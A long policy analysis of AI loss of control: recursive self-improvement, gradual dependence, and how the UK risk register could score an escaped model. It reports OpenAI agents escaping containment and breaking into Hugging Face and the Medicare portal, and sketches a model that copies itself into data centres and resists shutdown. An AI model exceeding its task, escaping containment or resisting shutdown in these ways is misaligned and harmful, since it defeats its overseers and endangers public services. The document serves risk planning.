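Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as if people would watch their own decline without organising against it. Jedlička expects resistance and perhaps major social conflict, possibly before AI can do what people fear, because people act on expectations as well as events. History supports the claim that people resist, but not that they usually succeed. If Jedlička is right, a slow loss of control could produce sudden crises along the way.

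### AI systems that build AI systems

AI companies have the same reasons as other employers to hand work over to AI, and the work they can hand over includes developing AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI models write code, design experiments and evaluate results for the next model, which then does the same work better for its successor. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* explains that this does not require a model to rewrite its own code or parameters.

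Human oversight could weaken if AI development speeds up and human review does not. For example, a company might take 12 months to develop a model and three months to review its safety. If each generation of AI halves the development time, the second model takes six months, the third takes three months, and the fourth takes six weeks. The fourth model would then be ready when people were halfway through reviewing the third. The company could wait for the review to finish, though a competitor in the same position might decide not to.

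Development speeds up this much only if AI accelerates nearly every part of the work. Playtech cites Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system, which sped up one of the calculations used to train Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 23%. This reduced total training time by about 1%, because everything else took as long as before.

DeepMind has published more evidence on the question than most, but its accounts conflict. In October 2026 it released a safety report on a new model, Gemini 4 Argon. The blogger thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the report included new assessments of loss of control and of how far AI had automated DeepMind's own research. According to a Russian news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), DeepMind saw no significant overall speed-up in its research and rated the risk of one as low for now.

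AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person's involvement. Both can be true because an agent can write most of a change that an engineer then has to correct or finish. People also checked every change before release, and they were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

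The share of changes that DeepMind left entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would take more than three and a half years to reach half of all changes. At the same percentage growth rate, it would take about 16 months, but two measurements are too few to tell which is more likely.

DeepMind's finding of no significant speed-up is also less certain than it sounds. It relied on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. DeepMind's internal index of Gemini's progress, based on 92 tests, rose about 30% faster after 1 April than before. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest speed-up could easily go undetected in a few months of data. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

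In late November, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that self-improvement had driven the recent leap in Gemini's capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*) and had sped up development (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). He said that Google would keep human oversight because of concerns about losing control. He did not say how much self-improvement had contributed (unwire.hk, 2026, *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*).

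Both accounts could be accurate. AI may have helped with many of the improvements without yet making research much faster overall, and Google released another model, Neon, between the report and the interview. Google has a commercial reason to advertise self-improvement, and a reason to rate a risk as low when it wants to release a model. Its leaders also disagreed in October. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", while Pichai said it was "pretty far from the end state".

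Pichai also called the 75% figure for AI-written code meaningless, because AI now influences all of Google's code. The share of changes that agents complete alone is a better measure of how much control people have given up, although it does not cover decisions about what to research.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February 2026 the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling in under five months, down from about eight months previously. This raises yearly growth from almost threefold to more than fivefold. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that, if trends continue, recursive self-improvement could cause AI's capabilities to advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham relied on the institute's research when he told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching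 "a dangerous tipping point" and called for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact.

The institute's figures make that conclusion plausible but do not establish it. Hacking tasks measure what a model can do, and a model that hacks well may still be poor at choosing research directions. The figures also do not show how quickly oversight methods are improving.

Some of the people in charge of AI development want help to slow it down if necessary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a statement signed by senior figures at the major Western AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This suggests they doubt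 that any one company could safely set the pace alone while competing with the others.

### A risk without a date

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks each risk down into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For a biological weapon, the hazard is an AI model that can help make one, the event is the weapon's release, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A gradual loss of control has no single defining event, which makes it hard to score for a risk register.

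In the benefits office, caseworkers might read every file in the first year but only one in ten by the third. By the sixth year, everyone who could decide a claim without the system has retired. In the eighth, ministers discover that the system has been refusing valid claims and that nobody can run the office without it. The office had already lost control by then, but no one can say when. An assessor asked in the fourth year how likely a loss of control was could reasonably answer that it was close to zero, because nothing had gone wrong, or close to certain, because it was already under way. The impact is also hard to score, because losing the ability to decide claims by hand does no harm until someone needs it.

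Officials could get round this by scoring and rehearsing a related event that has a date, such as the sudden failure of an AI system that handles payments across the country. But the plan would mainly cover getting the system running again, and a country that became very good at this might depend on the system even more.

It is also unclear which department should be responsible for the risk. Each ministry may have good reasons for its own use of AI, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe results from many such decisions combined. Officials might learn more from tracking a few figures over the years, such as how often staff overrule a system and how long they would need to resume the work by hand.

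Recursive self-improvement makes even that approach less reliable. An assessor who treats the handover of AI research to AI systems as a slow trend would expect years of warning, but if the handover made research much faster, its last stage could take only months.

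## How the United Kingdom's risk register treats loss of control

The British government classifies AI as a chronic risk and plans for it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Officials have written loss-of-control scenarios, but these are in a separate register of AI risks at the science department. Whether one of them could move into the National Risk Register depends on how officials score risks.

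### How officials score a risk

Every entry in the register begins in the classified National Security Risk Assessment, where the department in charge of a risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published guidance from the Cabinet Office unit that used to run the process. Under that guidance, a scenario had to be "challenging yet plausible" and rest on information such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. The UK government's 2026 description of the process is looser and mentions consultation with experts as well as data from many sources. Scenarios leave out highly unlikely extremes, so the "worst case" is milder than the worst thing that could happen.

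The department then scores the scenario's impact from 1 to 5. It considers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score. In 2026, for example, officials raised the score for loss of drinking water to 5 (catastrophic) after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought.

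Likelihood also has five scores. The last two columns of the table convert the top of each band into a yearly chance, assuming the chance is the same every year.

| Score | Chance within the period | Top of the band per year, over five years | Top of the band per year, over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 98 | 1 in 40 |
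| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 18 | 1 in 7 |
| 5 | Above 25% | No limit | No limit |

According to the UK government's guide to the 2026 register, officials score non-malicious risks over five years and malicious ones, such as cyber attacks, over two, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. The government's progress report of July 2026 gives the period as two to five years, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give it as two. Their figure probably comes from an earlier version of the method. They cite works from 2018 and 2021 for it, and in January 2023 the astronomer Lord Rees was still complaining that the published likelihoods covered only two years (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

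The choice of period can change a score. An event with a 2.5% chance of happening each year has a 12% chance over five years, which scores 4, but only a 4.9% chance over two years, which scores 3. Classifying an event as malicious may therefore lower its score, even when officials agree about everything else.

Mengesha and colleagues also report that the assessment excludes risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. The government's current guide gives no such threshold. Its lowest band covers anything below 0.2%, which includes a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 (about 0.005% over five years). Officials may still apply a threshold in the classified assessment, and leaving out highly unlikely extremes could have a similar effect. But a threshold that low would be a weak reason to exclude loss of control, since some forecasts put the likelihood of severe AI risks well above it.

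After expert panels review the scores, officials plot each risk on a grid of likelihood against impact and publish most of the results. They leave some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register, so the classified assessment can include risks that the public register does not.

### AI in the register since 2023

AI first appeared in the register in August 2023. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023) quotes the government's description of AI's implications as "spanning chronic and acute", including more misinformation and a less competitive economy. The government promised a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. But CSO Online's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* (2023) found no detailed assessment of how AI could threaten the country. Darren Jones, then an opposition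 MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and called for a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track the danger.

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023), all the chronic risks together took up three pages. In the *Chronic risks analysis* of July 2025, the UK government gave AI alone four. The entry concentrates on the most advanced models and covers a wide range of harms:

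- biased decisions, and data that attackers have deliberately corrupted;
- disinformation, fraud, child abuse material and easier cyber attacks;
- job losses, which could also reduce income tax revenue;
- an arms race that makes international agreement on misuse harder.

The analysis also links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its closest reference to loss of control is a remark that rapid progress could outpace safety measures. It does not describe an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes, or people who can no longer stop one. This omission is surprising because Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit only 20 months earlier. Three months after the analysis came out, the head of MI5 raised the possibility of AI systems that evade human oversight.

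The clearest official statement on loss of control came on 25 February 2026, when the minister Dan Jarvis answered the parliamentary question about the next register. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that the science department had an AI Risk Register covering the full spectrum of AI risks to the country, including loss-of-control scenarios. He did not describe the scenarios, give their scores or say who would act on them.

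A second question, to the science department, was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparations across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, replied on 5 March. The answer, also in Parallel Parliament, covered the AI Security Institute's research on whether models could evade control, and a fund of up to £27 million for research on making AI behave as intended. Both could help prevent a loss of control, but Narayan did not name a mechanism for coordinating departments.

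The government published its next register on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* announced that it had added seven risks and removed one, disruption to Russian gas supplies. The additions include interference in democracy, cyber attacks on water, data infrastructure and police systems, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. None of the additions the government has described is loss of control over AI.

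The accompanying guide again treats AI as a chronic risk. It adds that the government monitors how AI affects risks already in the register, and gives the example of automated cyber attacks, which are faster and need less skill. An AI system that attacks somebody without being told to fits neither the description of a cyber attack, in which people use AI as a weapon, nor that of a digital resilience failure, in which technology breaks down.

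OpenAI's agents had just done that to Hugging Face, which locked the last of them out the day before the register appeared. The register could hardly have reflected the incident. In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked the government how it assessed the incident and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

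Three days later, Narayan (2026) gave Parliament the fullest British account of loss of control so far in *Artificial intelligence update*, though without using the term. Narayan covered incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, and warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI advanced faster than people's ability to control it. The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the ability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not mention the National Risk Register or name a lead department for loss of control.

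In October Narayan promised better preparation for serious incidents involving autonomous AI and said the government would look at how companies could report such incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plans contained no new powers, no timetable and no obligations on developers.

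On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Jones had wanted something similar in 2023. By the time of the announcement, Jones had become Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and had presented to Parliament the 2026 register, which still classified AI as a chronic risk.

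### Scoring a severe loss of control

In the three-day case, a model that an AI company was testing copied itself to rented computers and did $40 million of damage before staff shut it down. That would be too small for a national register, but a worse version would be large enough. In that version, the company is American and cannot find every copy. The copies break into British data centres to get more computing power. By the third day, hospitals in several regions cannot open patient records and some benefit payments have stopped. Engineers clear one data centre, but the copies take over another. It takes three weeks to shut down all the known copies.

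This case easily meets the government's definition of an acute risk, even though AI in general is a chronic risk. Climate change is also a chronic risk, and the register has separate entries for floods and heatwaves.

Finding a lead department is harder. By September 2026 Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so either could take the risk on. The Cabinet Office would in any case help to lead the response to an emergency that affected both hospitals and benefits at once. But Britain relies on lead departments because they should have both the expertise and the means to act, and no department would have much power over the company. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that the country had no legal framework for the safety of frontier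 AI. Developers do not have to report incidents, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. The lead department could write a plan, but it would depend on the company's cooperation.

The older guidance causes most trouble with the scenario itself. Several parts of the scenario now have precedents. OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal went unnoticed for weeks. But hospitals losing their records and copies surviving repeated attempts to remove them have no precedent. If officials include only what has already happened, the scenario will be too mild to belong in the register, but if they go much further, a review panel could reasonably ask what evidence they have.

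The UK government already uses assumptions and evidence from abroad to describe other risks in its register. For a pandemic caused by "disease X", an unknown pathogen, it assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, while acknowledging that the real share could be higher or lower. It also used the 2025 blackouts in Spain and Portugal to improve its scenario for a national power cut in Britain. Officials could treat an escaped AI model the same way, using incidents abroad for the parts that have happened and stating their assumptions about the rest.

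Relying too heavily on precedent also has dangers. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, contrasts the death toll from Covid-19 with the 100 deaths the government had projected from a new infectious disease.

Impact is easier to score because officials already estimate what would happen if data infrastructure failed, and a hospital without patient records faces much the same problems whether the cause is a fire, a criminal or an AI system. The difficulty is at the top of the scale, where an event that only just qualifies as catastrophic gets the same score of 5 as would the permanent loss of control that Bengio, Hendrycks and their colleagues fear most. Scenarios also leave out highly unlikely extremes, so an assessor who considers permanent loss of control very unlikely would not score it at all.

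Estimating likelihood is the most serious obstacle. Officials would first have to decide whether the event is malicious, because malicious risks are assessed over two years and accidents over five. Nobody intended the attack, which suggests five years. But malicious risks get the shorter period because they change quickly, and AI does too. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. The trend may well slow down, but an assessor who has to give a five-year likelihood is partly guessing what the technology will be able to do by the end of the period.

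Officials also have no record of similar events to count. They can count attacks by people who use AI, and Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more of these to the National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. For an escaped model that resists removal, assessors would have to rely on expert judgement, and experts differ widely. If one expert put the chance over five years at 3% and another at 33%, their scores would be 3 and 5, and an average would suggest more certainty than either expert has.

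A review panel can expose weak reasoning behind such numbers but can't supply the missing data. The register still includes scores for some risks with little relevant history, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, although uncertainty about their likelihood makes those scores less useful.

Publishing the scenario might be the most useful step for a risk like this one. Local emergency planners, health managers and cloud companies would be among those who have to keep hospitals open, and they cannot prepare for a scenario that only the science department has seen. England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, write their own registers based on local conditions and use the national register as an overview. A public version could tell them how long records might be unavailable and leave out anything that would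 help an attacker.

### What reviewers have criticised

The Lords committee saw a restricted version of the classified assessment and concluded that it was not rigorous enough to justify the government's confidence in it. The committee found a bias against risks that are unlikely but very damaging, and little allowance for long-term risks or for one failure setting off others. It thought that scoring risks by likelihood and impact could be misleading because it gave officials false confidence in their priorities. It also criticised excessive secrecy, which kept needed information from local responders and businesses.

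Hilton had similarly told the committee in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, drawing on 12 interviews with civil servants, that the assessment did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood was hard to estimate. This criticism would apply to loss of control even if it turned out to be fairly likely, because a likely risk can still be hard to estimate. In the Lords debate, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, one committee member who had joined hoping to work on extreme risks from technologies such as AI called the system "completely deficient" at assessing and planning for long-term risks. Lord Rees wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead.

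The UK government agreed with the spirit of the committee's report and accepted many of its recommendations. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023), a minister credited the committee and an external review by the Royal Academy of Engineering with changes to the classified assessment. The Academy published lessons from its review in April 2023. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks depend on one another. The severe case illustrates this dependence, because the damage spreads from a data centre to hospitals and benefits.

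Some of these criticisms are now less justified. Non-malicious risks are assessed over a period longer than two years, chronic risks have their own analysis, and the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* introduced more frequent reassessment. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, welcomed the early plans for chronic risks in 2023. James Ginns, its head of risk management policy, was particularly looking forward to work on AI and biosecurity, CSO Online reported. But it is still hard to score a risk that nobody can estimate with confidence.

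Mengesha and colleagues would avoid that problem by starting from what a government needs to be able to do. One of their examples closely resembles the three-day case. Officials can ask who would detect such an event, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers could stop it, without knowing how likely it is. This approach is useful for planning, and answering those questions would immediately show how weak the lead department's powers are. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend. Mengesha and colleagues accept that a broad set of scenarios would produce more demands than any government could fund, so somebody would still have to choose among them.

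### Chronic or acute?

Critics sometimes understate the case for keeping AI as a chronic risk. AI affects so many other dangers that a single entry could not cover it, and the government already requires the owners of those risks to take it into account. The government also prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services, so a separate plan for hospitals losing their records to an AI system might duplicate the one for losing them to criminals.

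A cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026 gives this argument some support, because officials could limit the damage without knowing who the attacker was. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the authorities did not yet know who was responsible. The government still took some services offline as a precaution and kept benefit payments going, and Burnham said it had been prepared for this scenario.

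The chronic method is also better suited to some of the uncertainty, including the uncertainty about gradual dependence on AI. The government developed it because probabilities work poorly for risks that build up over many years. Officials instead collect evidence, imagine several futures and trace how risks affect one another. They encourage organisations to consider consequences up to 20 years away, whereas the acute register covers only five years.

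Narayan's account of the summer's incidents offers another reason for caution about an emergency entry. All arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, and Narayan said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. If so, enforcing good security at AI companies may do more than writing an emergency plan. That is an argument about priorities, though, and a risk can deserve both, just as the government tries to prevent terrorist attacks and also plans for them. Narayan also acknowledged that the organisations affected had met the cyber security standards in their own countries, so potential victims cannot rely on ordinary precautions alone.

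Planning for shared consequences works less well when the cause affects the response. While engineers restore a power grid, an AI system that is still running could interfere with their repair tools or move to another data centre, which a storm could not do. The pandemic plans that assumed influenza had a similar weakness. Hospitals could use the same backup records after any attack, but responders would also have to find copies of the AI system and know whom to call at the AI company and the firms renting out the computers.

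Officials now reassess acute risks regularly, while the *Chronic risks analysis* is a snapshot that the government plans to replace before the end of the current Parliament, which could last until 2029. AI is changing faster than most of the acute risks, so the document updated less often is a poor place for the only published assessment of it. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the chronic classification leaves the National Capabilities Assessment, a review of the country's ability to respond to emergencies, as the only current route for acute AI preparedness. The incident response programme that Narayan described in September, after their paper came out in August, is at least one more route.

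Officials can include a subject in both categories. The chronic analysis covers terrorism, cyber security and animal disease, and the register also has entries for terrorist attacks, cyber attacks and outbreaks of animal disease. The government could do the same with AI by keeping the general risk in the chronic analysis and adding an acute scenario for a system that escapes its operator's control. The science department's scenarios might provide a starting point. The likelihood score would be unreliable, and the government should publish a range with it, but the entry would give the risk an owner and local planners something to prepare for.

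An acute entry would not address a gradual loss of control, such as staff in a benefits office slowly forgetting how to decide claims without AI. That risk belongs in the chronic analysis, where the AI entry covers possible job losses but omits the control people may give up.

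## Estimates of damage and likelihood

An emergency entry for loss of control would need scores for impact and likelihood. Officials can estimate the impact partly from ordinary power cuts and IT failures, but they have little except expert opinion for estimating the likelihood. Two surveys from 2025 give fairly high figures, but neither asked quite the question that officials would need answered to score the risk.

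### How lost control becomes national damage

An AI system that nobody can stop does little harm until it affects something people depend on. It might do so by breaking into other organisations' computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or because people may already have connected it to something important. *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), a submission by the Australian charity Good Ancestors to its government, warns that energy, water, communications and transport systems could all come to use the same developer's model. If something compromised that model, the damage could spread between sectors within hours.

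According to the UK government's guide to its 2026 register, a total failure of the grid would instantly cut off everyone without a backup generator, and water, sewage, fuel distribution and communications would rapidly fail too. Backup plans help less if the same AI system has disrupted several services. For example, a hospital can run on its generator as long as fuel keeps arriving, but the system that disrupted the grid might also schedule the fuel deliveries. Older British guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, would have understated such a case because it scored only single events, not several risks occurring at once.

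Financial damage is easy to exaggerate. In the flash crash of 2010, share values briefly fell by a trillion dollars, but the cost to the country was far lower because people who sold at the lowest prices lost money to the people who bought from them. A long payments failure does more lasting damage because shops lose sales they may never recover and some households cannot buy food.

The harm from losing data depends partly on how long the problem goes unnoticed. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal. If an AI system spent eight weeks altering medical records, the recent backups would contain the alterations too. Staff would have to restore a copy from before the break-in and reconstruct the records made since, and some patients might already have received the wrong treatment. Many of the resulting deaths would be indirect,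 from delayed operations or wrong doses, and officials would struggle to count them.

Stopping an AI system can also be expensive. Suppose a system that manages orders for a supermarket chain starts sending deliveries to the wrong places, which costs the chain £5 million a day. Switching it off would cost £20 million a day for the week that staff need to take over the work, or £140 million in total. Leaving it on while engineers looked for a repair would be cheaper for the chain if they found one in less than four weeks, but it could do serious harm to the country if the system interfered with other companies in the meantime. The impact estimate should include the cost of a shutdown, because the chain would not have needed one if the system had stayed under control.

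The worldwide IT outage of July 2024 gives an idea of the scale of damage that a loss of control could cause. The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines, banks and hospitals lost access to their systems. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but repairs took days. No one was trying to undo those repairs, whereas an AI system that was still running could crash the same computers again.

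Estimates of damage from loss of control should not include job losses from AI that works as intended. Suppose a bank replaces 2,000 call-centre workers with an AI system, which then starts closing customers' accounts and the bank cannot stop it. The estimate should include the customers' losses but not the workers' lost wages. To separate the two, assessors can ask whether the damage would have happened even if the system had kept doing what its operators wanted. Job losses can still add to the damage from loss of control, because a bank without call-centre workers will find it more expensive to switch the system off.

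### How much damage counts

Published thresholds for serious damage from AI differ by a factor of several thousand. The lowest comes from the *Australian AI Legislation Stress Test*, a survey of 64 experts that Good Ancestors published in August 2025. On the survey's scale, harm is "moderate" from about nine deaths or A$20 million (roughly US$13 million) and "catastrophic" above 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion. Good Ancestors' cybersecurity submission, *Horizon 2* (2025), reproduces this scale.

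*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, has the highest threshold for "catastrophic" harm, at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. The threshold in California's SB 53 falls between this one and the lowest.

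| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test, "moderate" | About 9 | A$20 million | A$2.2 million |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | More than $1 billion of property damage | $20 million |
| Stress test, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 | More than A$20 billion | A$20 million |
| Delphi study, "catastrophic" | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

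The last column divides the financial loss on each scale by the number of deaths. This ratio is not meant as the value of a life, but it shows how differently the scales weigh money against deaths. The Delphi scale treats an event that costs $100 billion and kills nobody as being as catastrophic as one that kills a million people. Hurricane Katrina would qualify, because it did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, although it killed fewer than 2,000 people. An expert who gives a 15% chance of catastrophe on this scale may therefore be thinking of something like Katrina or of the end of civilisation.

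Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not be equivalent across types of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after experts testing the survey pointed out that some AI risks already cost more than that each year. The level below still ends at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level.

The 2024 outage cost more than five times SB 53's financial threshold, although it is doubtful whether lost business counts as property damage under that law. Its cost also exceeded the threshold of about $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use for loss of control. The outage would have had to cost 18 times as much to reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level.

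The two surveys differ partly because they consider populations of different sizes. Their catastrophic thresholds for deaths are fairly close in proportion to population. A thousand deaths in Australia is about one person in 27,000, and a million deaths worldwide is about one in 8,000. A national register needs a threshold suited to one country, and the stress test's moderate level is probably too low for that, since a coach crash can kill nine people without requiring a national plan.

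### The Australian stress test

The stress test was based on the British risk assessment because Australia did not have one of its own. Experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law estimated the chance that each of five AI threats would cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years. They then rated how severe the harm could be if it occurred. The stress test defined loss of control as an AI company losing control of a model through self-replication, recursive self-improvement or the bypassing of containment measures.

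*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), by the same authors as the stress test, puts the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%. The median severity rating was "catastrophic". The table shows the share of experts who gave each threat high ratings; "likely" means a chance of at least 55%.

| Threat | At least moderate harm is likely | Harm could be significant or worse | Government measures are inadequate |
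|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Misuse of openly released models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts disagreed considerably about loss of control. The headline figure for its likelihood is 10–20%, but nearly one in five gave a chance of 55% or more. On severity, 54% chose "catastrophic", but 26% thought the harm would be below "significant", which begins at 41 deaths or A$200 million. The headline range is also less precise than it looks, because it seems to be a band on a scale of verbal probabilities. British intelligence analysts use such a scale and, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record, call a chance of 5–25% "highly unlikely". The stress test describes the same chance as "far from a remote chance", which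 is also correct on that scale.

The result depends heavily on how the survey defined each threat. It counts an agent competently pursuing a goal its user did not set as an unauthorised action, but several definitions used by governments and researchers would count this as a loss of control. In the survey, 47% of experts considered harm from unauthorised actions likely, compared with only 18% for loss of control, so a broader definition of loss of control could have produced a much higher estimate from the same people. The attack on Hugging Face would fit either category, since the agents exceeded their task and got past OpenAI's containment.

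A more serious problem is that the two ratings, side by side, can be misread as a 10–20% chance of more than 1,000 deaths. The 10–20% is the chance of at least *moderate* harm, while "catastrophic" describes how severe the harm could be. The 54% of experts who chose "catastrophic" were also judging potential severity, so that figure is not the probability of catastrophe either. If half of the harmful cases became catastrophic, the five-year chance of catastrophe would be 5–10%. If one in ten did, it would be 1–2%.

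The stress test describes loss of control as comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, using the British register as a benchmark. The two probabilities cover different kinds of event, which weakens the comparison. The UK government's 5–25% is the chance of a specific catastrophic pandemic scenario, whereas an incident that cost A$25 million could be enough to count towards the stress test's figure. The two risks might still be similar, but the survey does not show it.

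It is also unclear whether the experts were rating the damage from one event or from a typical year. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release about the stress test, describes the severity of another threat in deaths per year. A yearly total makes sense for a threat such as fraud, but loss of control might happen once or never, so a yearly total would be hard to compare with a register entry.

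### Yearly chances and the British minimum

Comparing the stress test with older British rules requires a yearly figure. If the chance is the same every year, the conversion is:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − five-year chance)^(1/5)

A five-year chance of 10% is equivalent to about 2.1% a year, and 20% to about 4.4%. Dividing by five would give 2% and 4%, which is slightly too low because it double-counts futures with events in two different years.

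The stress test's estimate is 2,100 to 4,400 times the old British minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year. Even if the experts had overestimated the chance a thousandfold, loss of control would still exceed that minimum. An even earlier document, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), set an equivalent minimum for accidents and natural hazards of 1 in 20,000 over five years.

The guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published allowed officials to leave a risk out, while keeping it under review, if there was too little evidence to assess it or if its impact resembled that of a more likely risk. An official could therefore accept that loss of control was far more likely than 1 in 100,000 and still exclude it.

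A 10–20% chance of losing control of AI within five years would score 4 out of 5 for likelihood in the current British risk register. If officials classed loss of control as a malicious risk and looked only two years ahead, the chance would fall to about 4–9%, which could score 3 or 4.

The yearly risk is probably not constant, because AI is becoming more capable. If the risk doubled every year and came to 15% over five years, it would be about 0.5% in the first year and 8% in the fifth. A constant rate with the same five-year total would be 3.2% every year. If the risk doubles, a government has more time to prepare but faces a much more dangerous final year. Yearly figures that assume a constant rate are useful for comparison with a minimum likelihood, but they are a poor forecast of any particular year.

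### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. The survey covered 24 risks, and experts answered only about those they knew well. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second description short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

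Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks, but several covered parts of it. The figures below are experts' average estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm.

| Risk | Connection to loss of control | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI that could do mass harm by hacking, deceiving or copying itself; includes misuse by people | 21.5% | 12% |
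| Misalignment | AI that acts against its designers' or users' goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Races that lead developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

Misalignment is the closest match for active loss of control, though a misaligned system can do harm while people can still stop it. Loss of human agency, in which people delegate key decisions to AI, is closer to passive loss of control. Another category covers interactions between AI agents, such as collusion and cascading failures. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from each of these three categories at more than 5%, even with mitigations.

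Adding the figures together could count the same event more than once. For example, a misaligned system that hacks a power grid after a rushed release could belong in all three rows of the table. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, warns against combining the probabilities for this reason.

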